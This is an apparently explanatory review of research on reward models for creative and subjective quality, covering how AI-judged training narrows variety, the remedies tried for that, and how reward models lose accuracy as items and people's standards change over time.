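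The larger trained generator, with 30 billion parameters, won 81.5% of these contests on the earlier papers and 83.0% on the later ones. The smaller one, with 4 billion, won 76.5% and 76.0%. When Tong and colleagues trained the larger generator using a version of the judge that had not yet been trained on citations, it still won 73.0% and 70.5%. About two-thirds of the larger generator's gain over a 50% win rate therefore required no citation data.

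On the earlier papers, the larger generator also won 54.2% of contests against the three voting models, up from 30.3% before training. It won most of its contests against GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 but only 43.0% against Gemini 3 Pro.

AI models did all of this judging, and nobody has carried out the ideas to see whether they work, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge. The voting models may favour the same things as the judge that supplied the reward, such as ambitious abstracts. If so, training could raise the win rate without improving the ideas. Something similar happened in the test of psychological depth in short stories, where the AI judge favoured reasoning models far more strongly than readers did. A few hundred blind comparisons by researchers in the relevant fields would be a much stronger test.

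### Loss of variety

A generator can write good stories and still write nearly the same one every time. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives three stories that a model wrote from the opening words "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman called Elara vanishes, her side of the bed is cold, and a man called Liam is left behind. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, one answer-only judge's generator opened 94% of its stories with the same line when its rating was highest. A judge given only one or two stories at a time can't penalise this repetition.

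Training can cause it even when the reward model is perfectly accurate. Suppose 60% of readers prefer story A to story B, and the original generator writes both equally often. Their rewards under the Bradley-Terry model then differ by ln 1.5. With the constant β set to 0.1, the formula behind direct preference optimisation multiplies A's odds by 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58, so the trained generator writes A 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that, when groups have conflicting preferences, this kind of training favours the majority's choice far more than the population does.

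Raters may also prefer what is familiar. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of chatbot answers that people had rated equally correct, and measured how probable each answer was under a model with no post-training. People tended to rate the more probable answer as more helpful. The researchers wrote the reward as true quality plus α times the logarithm of this probability, and estimated α at 0.57 with one model and 0.65 with another. Among equally good texts, training then gives:

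new probability ∝ original probability<sup>1 + α/β</sup>

Suppose a generator has three equally good ways to begin a story and uses them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6, and the shares become 95%, 4% and less than 1%.

The evidence that raters favour familiar text comes from pairs of chatbot answers, so it is less direct for fiction. The pairs were matched only for correctness, so the more familiar answers may also have been clearer. Preference data also can't explain the whole loss of variety. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from successive versions of one model. It fell from 45.4% to 20.8% after the model learned to imitate example answers, before any preference data was used, and then to 10.8% after it learned from preferences.

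Models also make safer choices within a single story. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave 28 models the beginnings of stories from *The New Yorker* and from writing workshops. Each model wrote the next sentence, and Sui used the model's probabilities to measure how surprising that sentence and the author's were. The author's was two to four times as surprising. Some of that gap is inevitable, because the model sampled its own sentence from those same probabilities.

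Post-training raised the ratio from 2.2 to 3.9 for one Gemma model but barely changed it for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small. Sentences that were more surprising scored only slightly higher for quality, with an average correlation of about 0.1. The quality scores came from Chakrabarty and colleagues' reward model, not from readers.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models produce outputs more varied than the human texts they should resemble, and that training on examples can correct both too much and too little variety.

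If post-training makes a model write predictably, it might also make the model prefer predictable writing when it acts as a judge. Training the next generator against that judge would narrow its writing even further. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tested for this preference in two families of 7-billion-parameter models at successive stages of post-training. The models' stories did become more predictable, by 7–9% in one family and about 24% in the other, as measured by how surprising they were to a model from outside the family.

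Post-training made none of the judges even one percentage point more likely to choose the more predictable of two stories when asked which was better. With only ten prompts, the study can't rule out a shift of about five points on the pairs that differed most. When the judges were asked which story was more creative, post-training increased the advantage of longer stories, and one post-trained judge chose a scrambled copy over the intact story 87% of the time. A growing preference for predictable writing is an unlikely cause of narrowing, at least for these models.

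### Remedies

The standard remedy is the penalty on KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it only slowed the generator's movement away from the original. At any given distance, the outputs were as good without the penalty as with it, so it had the same effect as stopping early. A strict penalty can also block real improvement. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* tried five values of β with an answer-only judge, and the peak rating from the reference was about 378 with the strictest value and 1,122 with the loosest.

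Loosening the penalty with a lower β concentrates the outputs on a few high-scoring texts. According to *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), raising β preserves variety but keeps the generator close to the original version, which people like less. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* splits the penalty into two parts, so that developers can control the variety of the outputs separately from the pull towards the original generator. In automatic measurements of 100 stories, this increased variety with no loss of quality.

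Early stopping works if the developer knows when to stop. With the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, stopping at step 320 would have kept the rating of 803. But with the same judge, a generator with 8 billion parameters peaked around step 130, and smaller ones peaked near the end of training, so no single stopping point suits every generator. The training judge's scores don't show when quality starts to fall, so the developer needs people to compare new stories with ones from an earlier step. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is 5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a 60% preference for the newer stories from an even split.

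To correct the errors that training has exposed, the developer can have people compare the generator's latest stories, then retrain the reward model on their choices before continuing. None of the studies here tested this directly with people, but Gao and colleagues offer indirect support. Giving a reward model four times as many comparisons substantially improved the outputs, while going through the same comparisons four times made no difference. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models barely beat guessing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later gave a formula that predicts quality from the amount of preference data and how far the generator moves. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the paper's experiments, in which a 70-billion-parameter model again stood in for people.

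Larger judges also help. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the generator reached a higher peak with larger reward models. The same was true of the answer-only judges in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, where a 4-billion-parameter generator did best with the largest judge (14 billion). Across all the settings, each doubling of the judge's size went with a gain of about 136 points for answer-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. The trend was less regular for reasoning judges, and the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

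None of these measures rewards variety. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, do this by scoring ten stories for the same prompt as a group. Each story first has to pass at least two of three checks: it follows the prompt, it is complete, and it contains no commentary. Only then does it earn a bonus for differing from the others in genre, style, tone and names. For a story with a single name, the name part of the bonus is:

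(1 − share of the other nine stories that use the name)<sup>5</sup>

If Elara appears in five of the ten stories, each of them earns (5/9)<sup>5</sup> = 0.05. A name that nobody else uses earns 1.

Three people rated sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts, on scales from 1 to 5. The method scored 4.02 for quality and 3.87 for variety. One rival method matched its quality but scored only 2.82 for variety. Another, DDPO, scored 1.79 for quality and 2.95 for variety. DDPO had done best on a standard automatic measure of variety, the distance between numerical representations of the texts, although fewer than 2% of its stories were complete. This is a good reason to set a minimum quality before rewarding variety. But the checks here set a low minimum, and a developer who cares about taste would want to add a reward model trained on readers' judgments.

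Variety can also come from supervised training. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) taught a model to insert a marker that switches it into freer writing, like that of a model before post-training. People rated its stories more creative than the ordinary post-trained model's in 70.3% of cases.

The easiest way to get more varied outputs is to change the prompt. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five stories at once, each with its probability, instead of one story at a time. On a scale from 1 to 4, people's ratings of the stories' variety rose from 2.74 with ordinary prompting to 3.06. Ratings of the variety of jokes rose more, from 1.83 to 3.01. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones.

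*Is the Judge Its Twin?* tested a related request on a small model, telling it to write one story that it would give a probability below 10%. The resulting stories were no less predictable than usual. Making the model's word choices more random did produce less predictable stories, but in a blind reading of four pairs, both raters preferred the ordinary story every time.

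## Checking whether the model goes out of date

A reward model learns from judgments people made before a certain date, but developers may use it for years afterward. If its accuracy falls, either the items or people's standards have changed. For example, a new image generator might produce pictures unlike any in the training data, or people might have tired of the glossy pictures they used to like. If only the items have changed, the old labels are still correct and the model just lacks examples of the new items. A change in standards makes some of the old labels wrong.

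### Telling the two causes apart

In a date-split test, a developer trains the model on items from before a certain date and tests it on later ones. Fein and colleagues ran this kind of test on Reddit stories. Their best models reached 78% accuracy, so much of what the models had learned still applied to the later stories. But without a matching test on older stories, we can't tell how much accuracy the models had lost.

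Even with that comparison, a date-split test can't show why accuracy fell, because both the items and the judgments are new. An anchor set, which is a fixed set of items that people judge again at intervals, can help because only the judgments can change.

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on comparisons of stories from 2025, and it picks the preferred story in 76% of held-out pairs from that year. On new stories in 2026, its accuracy is only 66%. The developer asks people in 2026 to judge the 2025 test pairs again. The last two columns show what the model's accuracy might be in each case:

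| Stories from | Judgments from | Mostly changed items | Mostly changed standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2025 | 76% | 76% |
| 2025 | 2026 | 75% | 67% |
| 2026 | 2026 | 66% | 66% |

If accuracy on the old stories has fallen only one point, to 75%, the new stories account for the other nine of the ten lost points. If it has fallen nine points, to 67%, changes in people's standards account for those nine. With 1,000 pairs, a difference of up to about 4 points could be chance, so a one-point fall is too small to show that standards have changed.

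The comparison is only fair if the developer recruits both panels in the same way and gives them the same instructions. It can also go wrong if the developer kept only the pairs on which the first panel clearly agreed. Suppose every pair splits people 60 to 40, and the developer keeps a pair only if all five judges chose the same story. The more popular story will have won 88% of the remaining pairs, but a majority of five new judges will choose it only 68% of the time. The accuracy of a model that always picks the more popular story would therefore seem to fall from 88% to 68%, although nobody's taste has changed.

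People also change some of their answers from one session to the next, as Keswani and colleagues found with choices about who should get a kidney. A developer can allow for both problems by having a second panel judge the anchor set a week or two after the first. Taste will hardly have changed in that time, so the second panel's results can serve as a baseline for later ones.

### When the items change

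New items can make a reward model much less accurate within weeks. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a social chatbot that plays characters its users create. Its developers retrained their reward model as new batches of human comparisons arrived in late 2024. The table shows how each version did on each batch.

| Latest training data | September test | October test | November test | December test |
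|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September version lost 15 points on a batch dated only 25 days later. Its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, no better than guessing, on a harder set of comparisons from live conversations in which annotators chose between replies at each turn.

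The drop in accuracy probably came from different kinds of replies in the later batches, since the developers kept releasing new versions of the chatbot. Changing taste is an unlikely explanation. It would have had to happen within a month and then stop, because the September version did no worse in December than in October. The December version was also as accurate on the September comparisons as the September version had been. If people had reversed their preferences, learning from the later comparisons should have made the model worse on the earlier ones.

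This isn't conclusive, because a model could recognise which month a reply came from and learn a different standard for each month. *CharacterFlywheel* attributes the agreement between batches to keeping the annotators' instructions nearly constant. Asking annotators in December to judge some of the September pairs again would have tested directly whether their standard had changed.

The cause is clearer in research on synthetic speech, where developers train models to predict how listeners will rate a voice's naturalness on a five-point scale. According to *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2022* (2022), these models typically fail on voices made by a method missing from their training data, even when the ratings come from the same listening test. The listeners' standards have had no time to change, so the new voices must be the cause.

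Cooper and Yamagishi came close to building an anchor set for speech in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (2021). They gathered old recordings from 187 sources, mostly entries in yearly contests held between 2008 and 2020, and had 304 new listeners rate them. Within each contest, the new average scores correlated with the original ones at 0.91 to 0.98. One voice from 2010 was still among the five best synthetic voices in the collection.

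The scores were less stable than the rankings, typically differing from the originals by 0.2 to 0.8 points. This doesn't show that listeners had become stricter or more lenient, because the new listeners heard good and bad voices from many years side by side, which can change how people use a scale. They were also native Japanese speakers judging English speech.

Cooper and Yamagishi also tested a model trained to predict ratings from the output of 13 speech systems. Its predictions correlated with the new ratings at only 0.03. The number of words that speech-recognition software got wrong was a much better predictor, with a correlation of −0.52. People's rankings had lasted for up to 13 years, but the model's predictions failed for voices outside its training data. Naturalness is probably an easier case than beauty, however, because crackles and robotic intonation bother most listeners.

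### When people become harder to please

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found something close to an anchor set in the records of Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and then vote for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". Many of the chatbots were versions that stayed unchanged for months. The researchers analysed 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of these versions.

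When the same two chatbots were compared, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month and averaged about 17% over the whole period. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But voters who chose a winner kept making much the same choices. During 2024, the "both are bad" share rose by about 14 points, while the stronger chatbot's share of the decisive votes stayed flat, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

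This can happen if people raise the standard an answer has to meet without changing their minds about which answer is better. Suppose a voter thinks two answers deserve a 6 and a 5 out of 10, and accepts anything above 5.5, so she votes for the 6. If she later expects at least 6.5, she will reject both, although she still thinks the first is better. Or she might have kept the same standard but started noticing more faults. We can't tell from the votes which explanation is right.

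Earlier research on online reviews, which Chen and colleagues summarise, attributed falling ratings mainly to changes in who was rating. Early buyers tend to like a product more than later buyers do. On Chatbot Arena, however, individual voters also became stricter. Among voters active for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.9 percentage points a month, and by 2.3 points when the researchers compared a voter's verdicts on the same pair of chatbots. People who joined later were stricter from their first vote. The researchers identified voters by network address, so some "voters" may have been several people.

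The main objection is that people may have asked the same chatbots harder questions as they learned what chatbots could do. The rise was smaller for easy questions in English, at 1.3 points a month, but adjusting for language, subject and difficulty hardly changed the overall figure. For frequently repeated questions, the estimate was 1.6 points, with a margin of error of almost 2 points. Harder questions could therefore explain part of the trend. Showing people the same saved answers again would rule this out.

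The results suggest that an absolute cutoff goes out of date faster than a ranking. If a developer trained a model on ratings from 2023 and keeps every answer that scores above 7, people in 2026 may find many of those answers unacceptable. The same model may still rank the answers well. Cutoffs can also drift the other way. Chen and colleagues cite a study which found that average ratings on an online labour market rose sharply without a matching rise in quality.

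Rankings of stories or pictures may be less stable than these rankings of chatbots. A stronger chatbot often wins because it makes fewer mistakes, and what counts as a mistake doesn't change with fashion.

### Why standards change

Chen and colleagues explain their results with a psychological theory in which people judge each thing against a reference point formed by everything similar they have come across. On this account, the reference point rose as chatbots improved, so an unchanged chatbot seemed worse. Voting across the whole site fits this explanation. A typical chatbot from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win, yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end of the period (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%). But the chatbots improved so steadily that the effect of this improvement can't be separated in these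 data from that of anything else that grew over the same months.

Standards can also change as new people replace old ones, even if nobody changes their mind. Griebel, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Locating the Leading Edge of Cultural Change*, measured changes in the language of fiction, literary studies and economics. In all three, younger authors' works were ahead of the general trend. This is evidence about writers, but many writers later become editors and reviewers. If a reward model learned from one generation of critics, its labels could slowly become less representative as those critics retire.

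People may also tire of a style once it becomes very common. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that between 2022 and 2024, the use of "delve" in academic papers rose by 1,360% and "underscore" by 1,062%, while "investigate" rose by only 9%. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) reports that "delve" and "intricate" became less common in paper abstracts after March and April 2024, around the time researchers identified them as typical of ChatGPT. Authors may have grown tired of the words or wanted to avoid looking as if they had used AI. Newer chatbots may also have used these words less.

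A style can also lose its appeal because too many people adopt it. In *Why We Like Things*, Nguyen (2026) argues that taste is partly social. She recalls a former partner who always knew which restaurants, exhibitions and albums to choose, and used this knowledge to associate herself with the right people and ideas. At the technology company where Nguyen later worked, colleagues trusted the senior designers as much for their taste as for their hard work. Nguyen came to believe that good taste made people "like, trust, and value you more".

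Her examples are personal, and she doesn't discuss reward models, but her argument suggests a problem for them. If people value a style partly because it sets them apart, they will value it less once anyone can produce it. Training a popular image generator on a reward model makes high-scoring styles common and easy to produce. The reward model could then go out of date because of its own influence, without any outside change in fashion.

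People whose expectations have risen may still rank two stories the same way, while people who are tired of a style or want to stand out may start to prefer the story without it. An anchor set should therefore include ratings to check whether people have become stricter, and comparisons to check whether their preferences have reversed.

Typical AI writing is an obvious place to look for such a reversal, but the evidence so far is indirect. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked trained writers to choose between passages based on style. When the AI models had worked from prompts alone, the odds of a writer choosing a passage fell by a factor of 6.3 for a one-point rise in its AI detector score. Experience may have made the writers more sensitive to the style than general readers, but the study tested everyone at only one point in time, so it can't show whether anyone's view had changed.

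Experience with AI text could also make people more tolerant of its faults. Lemmer-Webber (2026), in *But where does taste come from?*, argues that people who use AI tools become "nose-blind" to their faults. She gives the example of a blogger whose article on taste struck many readers as AI-written. The blogger was shocked on rereading it, and blamed a year of reading AI text and working beside it every day. One case can't show how common this is. A better test would be to have heavy and light users of AI judge a set of passages, then judge the same passages a year later.

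### Scientific Judge and the papers of 2025

Tong and colleagues ran one of the more detailed date-split tests of a learned taste. Their model, Scientific Judge, predicts which of two papers has more citations, using only their titles, abstracts and dates. All 720,341 training pairs came from papers published through 2024. In each pair, the more-cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own total.

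Some authors, universities and topics attract more citations regardless of the quality of the ideas, so the researchers also tested the judges on pairs of papers matched by author or topic. In 541 pairs, both papers came from the same computer scientist, in the same subject and the same quarter of a year. Another 245 pairs matched papers on closely related topics. Training on citations still raised the accuracy of the two Qwen3 judges by 8 to 12 points on these pairs, so they had learned more than which authors or broad topics attract citations. However, even closely related papers can differ in how fashionable they are.

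The researchers then tested the judges on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, using citation counts from July 2026. As before, a prediction counted only if it was right with the two papers shown in both orders. The table also includes each model before its citation training.

| Model | Untrained, papers through 2024 | Untrained, 2025 papers | Trained, papers through 2024 | Trained, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
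| Qwen3-30B | 69.7% | 71.7% | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.1% | 64.7% | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.5% | 59.3% | 81.5% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.2% | 56.1% | 79.9% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% | 47.1% | 76.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.0% | 25.1% | 72.8% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.3% | 23.3% | 61.9% | 66.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.3% | 45.5% | 57.9% | 58.7% |

The trained Qwen3-30B did as well on the 2025 papers as on the older ones, while the trained Qwen2.5-32B did 7.6 points worse. The untrained Qwen2.5-32B also did 4.2 points worse, so more than half of the trained model's drop is unrelated to its citation training. The training therefore helped Qwen2.5-32B by 3.4 points less on the 2025 papers than on the older ones.

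A difference of 3.4 points could be chance in a single model, but training helped seven of the eight models less on the 2025 papers. One of the seven was Qwen3-30B, where the benefit shrank from 13.0 points to 11.4. That model's accuracy held up because its untrained version did slightly better on the 2025 papers. The learned taste may have become slightly out of date in both families. But all eight models were tested on the same pairs, so they aren't eight separate pieces of evidence.

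The Qwen2.5 models' older training data probably explains some of the difference between the families. These models came out in September 2024, so their training data couldn't have included anything about the 2025 papers. The Qwen3 versions came out in July and August 2025, and their training data may have included many of them. To check this, Tong and colleagues looked separately at papers from September to December 2025, after both Qwen3 models were released. The trained Qwen3-30B scored 81.4% on these, compared with 83.4% on papers from January to July. The later set had only 194 pairs, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

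This makes it unlikely that Qwen3 did well just by remembering the papers. But those papers appeared within five months of Qwen3's release, while the Qwen2.5 models judged papers from up to 15 months after their own release. Llama 3.1 fits this explanation less well because it is older than Qwen2.5 and lost almost nothing, although its citation training had also taught it much less. One could settle this by giving a newer Qwen model the same citation training and testing it on papers that appeared more than a year after its release.

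The fall also varied by subject. The trained Qwen2.5-32B lost 12 points in computer science but less than 2 in physics. Popular topics change quickly in computer science, so a model from 2024 may not recognise those that attracted attention in 2025. If so, the papers being judged would have changed, but researchers could still value the same qualities in them.

Other tests suggest that part of what the judge learned isn't tied to particular topics. A Qwen3-30B judge trained only on computer science papers improved by 3 to 7 points in mathematics, physics and other subjects. The judge trained on all subjects also got better at predicting which of two machine-learning papers peer reviewers had scored higher, with accuracy rising from 76.8% before training to 88.5%. Each pair contained one paper scored near the top and one near the bottom, so these choices were easier than most. On 160 pairs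 of biology papers, training raised accuracy by 5.6 points to 70.6%, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

One year is too short to show whether a scientific taste lasts. By July 2026, the 2025 papers had had 7 to 19 months to collect citations. A paper that nobody noticed until 2030 would count as the worse of its pair, even if it later transformed its field. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations miss work recognised late. The date-split test therefore favours judges that recognise papers that become popular quickly, which may not be the papers that last.

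Citation records could also provide an anchor set. A developer could take a fixed group of papers from 2015 and rank them separately by the citations they received in 2018, 2021 and 2024. If the ranking changed, researchers would be valuing the same papers differently. Some of the change would reflect the papers' age, since most papers are cited less as they get older, but comparing papers of the same age would reduce this effect.

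### A century of poetry

In *The Longue Durée of Literary Prestige*, Underwood and Sellers (2016) tested a much longer period. They collected 360 volumes of English-language poetry that selective magazines had reviewed between 1820 and 1919, and 360 chosen at random from a large digital library, most of them by obscure authors. Their model had to predict which volumes had been reviewed, using only the frequencies of 3,200 common words.

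A single model for the whole century of poetry was right 79.2% of the time. Models trained on only 25 years were right about 76.8% of the time across the century. That average includes the 25 years each model trained on, so accuracy on the other periods probably fell by closer to 3 points. The researchers had expected to need a separate model for every twenty years, because literary histories describe several revolutions in poetry during the century.

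The model gave higher scores to concrete and rather dark language, with words such as "hollow" and "blind", and lower scores to uplifting words such as "homes" and "kindness". The same word list separated Byron from his obscure contemporaries in 1821 and T. S. Eliot from his in 1917. Poets slightly exaggerated the language that had worked in 1850, although Underwood and Sellers had thought that poets in 1915 might win attention by avoiding it. The wish to be different doesn't seem to have reversed this standard, but it may have led to many changes that word counts can't measure, such as the move to free verse.

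The cutoff did change. Poetry of all kinds gradually became darker and more concrete, so later volumes scored higher whether or not magazines had reviewed them. The model was right 77.5% of the time with a fixed cutoff, and only 79.2% when the researchers raised the cutoff over the years. As on Chatbot Arena, the standard for acceptance rose while the order of preference stayed much the same. The scores also followed the poets' birth dates more closely than publication dates, which fits the idea that new generations drive much of the change.

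The model was only 66.7% accurate for poetry published before 1840. It was also more accurate for American and Canadian poets (83.5%) than for British and Irish ones (74.7%), probably because the library's obscure books were mostly American. In *Finding the great divide*, Underwood adds that he and Sellers had expected the gap between prestigious and popular writing to widen around 1900, but they could not measure any widening.

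These results apply best to filtering a large and varied collection. Magazines reviewed some of these books harshly, so the model learned which poetry the critics thought worth discussing, not which poetry they liked. That broad distinction could stay the same even if the finer preferences that decide between one generator's outputs changed.

Unlike the poets, a generator trained on a reward model changes its writing to score well on that model, and developers may replace the generator several times a year. The chatbot's reward model in *CharacterFlywheel* lost 15 points in less than a month, about five times what the poetry models lost over decades. Even if people's taste changes as slowly now as it did in the nineteenth century, a reward model can go out of date quickly because the items it judges change fast.

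## Updating the model and deciding which changes to follow

How to update a reward model depends on what has changed. If only the items have changed, the developer can keep the old labels and add judgments of the new items. If people's standards have changed, the developer also has to decide how much to trust the old labels and whether the model should follow the change.

### Moving the cutoff

The easiest update is to leave the model unchanged and raise the score an item needs to pass. This works when people have become stricter but still rank items in the same order, as happened on Chatbot Arena.

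Chen and colleagues estimated the size of such a correction for each unchanged chatbot by using votes on other unchanged chatbots to measure how much stricter people had become each month. Allowing for this reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 percentage points a month to 0.19. Most of the change was common to all the chatbots, so judging a few old items alongside the new ones can show how far to move the cutoff.

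### Dropping or discounting old judgments

When people's order of preference has changed, the simplest remedy is to retrain on a recent window, such as the last 12 months. This is common in recommender systems, which choose films, products or adverts for each user. *Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint* (2022) quotes one industrial team's view that older data "becomes less relevant to future problems". Training on a short window also takes less compute.

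The drawback is that the model loses information that is still true. *How to Retrain Recommender System?* (2020) warns that repeated updates on new data alone can erase information about users' long-term interests. *Memento* (2026) partly addresses this in Meta's advertising models by finding the old examples most relevant to current data and training on them again. This improved predictions more than replaying old examples at random.

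A gentler method keeps all the data but gives older judgments less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, call their version non-stationary direct preference optimisation, where "non-stationary" means that preferences change over time. It multiplies the ordinary loss for each comparison by a weight:

weight = γ<sup>age</sup>

Age is the number of time steps between a judgment and the newest one, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The same weights also work for a separate Bradley-Terry reward model.

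With a monthly discount of 0.95, the newest judgments count fully. A judgment a year older counts 0.95<sup>12</sup> = 0.54, and one two years older counts 0.29. If the developer collects equal numbers every month, 36 months of data carry the weight of about 17 new months:

(1 − 0.95<sup>36</sup>) ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 16.8

A steeper discount makes the estimate less stale but noisier, because fewer judgments have much influence. Suppose a developer collects 100 choices a month between ornate and plain designs for three years, and wants to estimate the share of people who now prefer plain designs, which is in fact near half. The table gives the typical error from noise and staleness combined, in percentage points, for three speeds of change.

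| Monthly discount | Average age of the data, in months | Error if taste is stable | Error if the share moves 1 point a year | Error if it moves 3 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | **0.8** | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| 0.95 | 12.3 | 0.9 | **1.4** | 3.2 |
| 0.90 | 8.2 | 1.2 | **1.4** | 2.4 |
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | **1.9** |
| Last 12 months only | 5.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

A discount of 0.95 does almost no harm if taste is stable, but it only partly corrects for a fast change. More choices per month reduce the noise, so a steeper discount becomes practical.

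Son and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified model, in which the recommended discount gets steeper as the total change in preferences grows. Under their guarantee, halving the error bound takes about 16 times as much data when preferences change, compared with four times for standard methods when preferences are stable.

### Simulated change and real change

Son and colleagues tested their method on a small Llama 2 model with data spread over 100 time steps, but they simulated the drift. In one set of experiments, the source of the labels switched from one reward model to another at a certain step. In another, the labels gradually moved from the opinions of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil.

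With a discount of 0.95 per step, the model predicted the final country's opinions with over 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for ordinary training. The advantage reached about 20 points when the reward model switched late and nearly all the labels changed. When preferences did not change, discounting did no harm. But on one dataset, discounting made little difference unless the old and new reward models disagreed on more than 70% of the labels, and a real change in taste would rarely reverse so many choices.

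In a simpler simulation, using only a recent window of data eventually worked as well as discounting, but only if the window was the right length. Windows that reached back before the change included conflicting preferences, and very short windows slowed training.

Results were different with real dated ratings. Yehuda Koren's 2009 paper *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* used Netflix film ratings, where preferences had certainly changed over the years. The blog post *Time effects in recommendations* (2009) quotes his surprising finding that predictions improved as he discounted old ratings less. Koren argued that windows and discounts throw away too much information, and he modelled the changes over time instead.

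For example, Communications of the ACM reports that a typical film's ratings rose as its DVD aged. A model can learn this trend and correct for it, and still learn from an old rating that someone likes screwball comedies. In Son and colleagues' harshest simulations, an old label was usually wrong, whereas most of what an old film rating reveals about a person may still be true. A developer should therefore try several weights for old judgments, including full weight, and keep the one that gives the best predictions of the newest judgments.

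### Changing the prompt and tracking each user

If a judge learns from examples in its prompt, a developer can update it in minutes, without training, by replacing the old examples with new ones. This may not change the judge's verdicts much, since examples in the prompt often have little effect. Son and colleagues tried a related shortcut, adding the time step to each prompt so that the model could learn how preferences had changed, but it barely helped.

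Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, compared prompting with training on real people's old preferences. In 2023, 1,500 people had rated chatbot answers for a dataset called PRISM. The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on those ratings. In September 2025, almost two years later, 530 of the same people compared four versions without knowing which was which:

| Version | Share of first answers that people liked best |
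|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, with settings learned for each user | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
| Original model | 22.0% |
| Description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% |

The old ratings were still useful, but the study did not train a version on new ratings, so it cannot show how much an update would add. Answer length explains part of the result, because people tended to prefer longer answers. The trained versions wrote longer answers, and the prompted version wrote the shortest. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, most of the advantage of training on everyone's ratings disappeared, but the version with personal settings stayed ahead.

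Tracking each user lets a system update the model only for people whose taste has changed, but it requires a steady supply of judgments from every user. *Do Loyal Users Enjoy Better Recommendations?* (2022) found that recommendations were better for users with recent activity, and that a long history could make recommendations worse.

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) aims to forget only the outdated part of a user's history. Someone who starts to want longer answers may still want formal ones. Using only recent data or discounting older data would weaken the evidence about both length and formality.

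PEARL chooses one of several answers and receives only the user's rating of that answer. It tracks how much evidence it has about different combinations of user and answer features. When its prediction of a rating is further off than usual for that user, PEARL lowers its confidence about the combination involved and tries more answers like the one it mispredicted. Its confidence about other combinations stays the same.

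The test used real PRISM ratings but simulated the change by reversing some users' ratings, so that their favourite answers became their least favourite. The table gives the average rating of the chosen answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Users with reversed ratings | PEARL | Updated model that always picks its favourite | Model never updated | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.684 | 0.664 | 0.554 |
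| 25% | 0.651 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

When half the users reversed their preferences, the best recent window scored only 0.560. Keeping the model updated improved results more than PEARL's selective forgetting did.

The simulation does not test the situation that motivates PEARL. It reverses all of a user's ratings at once, so the change is partial only in that other users stay the same. The results also come after ten passes through the same interactions, which a real app could not repeat. After one pass with half the users reversed, PEARL led by only 0.004, which could be chance. With a quarter reversed, it was 0.013 behind the model that always chose the highest-scoring option.

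### Which changes deserve to be followed

A method that adapts quickly will also adapt to mistakes. Keswani and colleagues argue that a model should follow changes that come from reflection or new information and ignore those that come from fatigue or inattention.

The timing of a change in a judge's answers helps to show whether the judge was tired or had reconsidered. A tired judge becomes erratic late in a session and should recover by the next day, while a considered change should last and point in a consistent direction. The developer can also show people two of their own conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by and why.

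Kirk and colleagues showed people the descriptions they had written in 2023 of how they wanted AI to behave. 92% agreed that the description still reflected their preferences, but 47% edited it when given the chance, mostly in small ways. People may agree with their own words out of politeness or habit, so the edits are probably more informative than the agreement.

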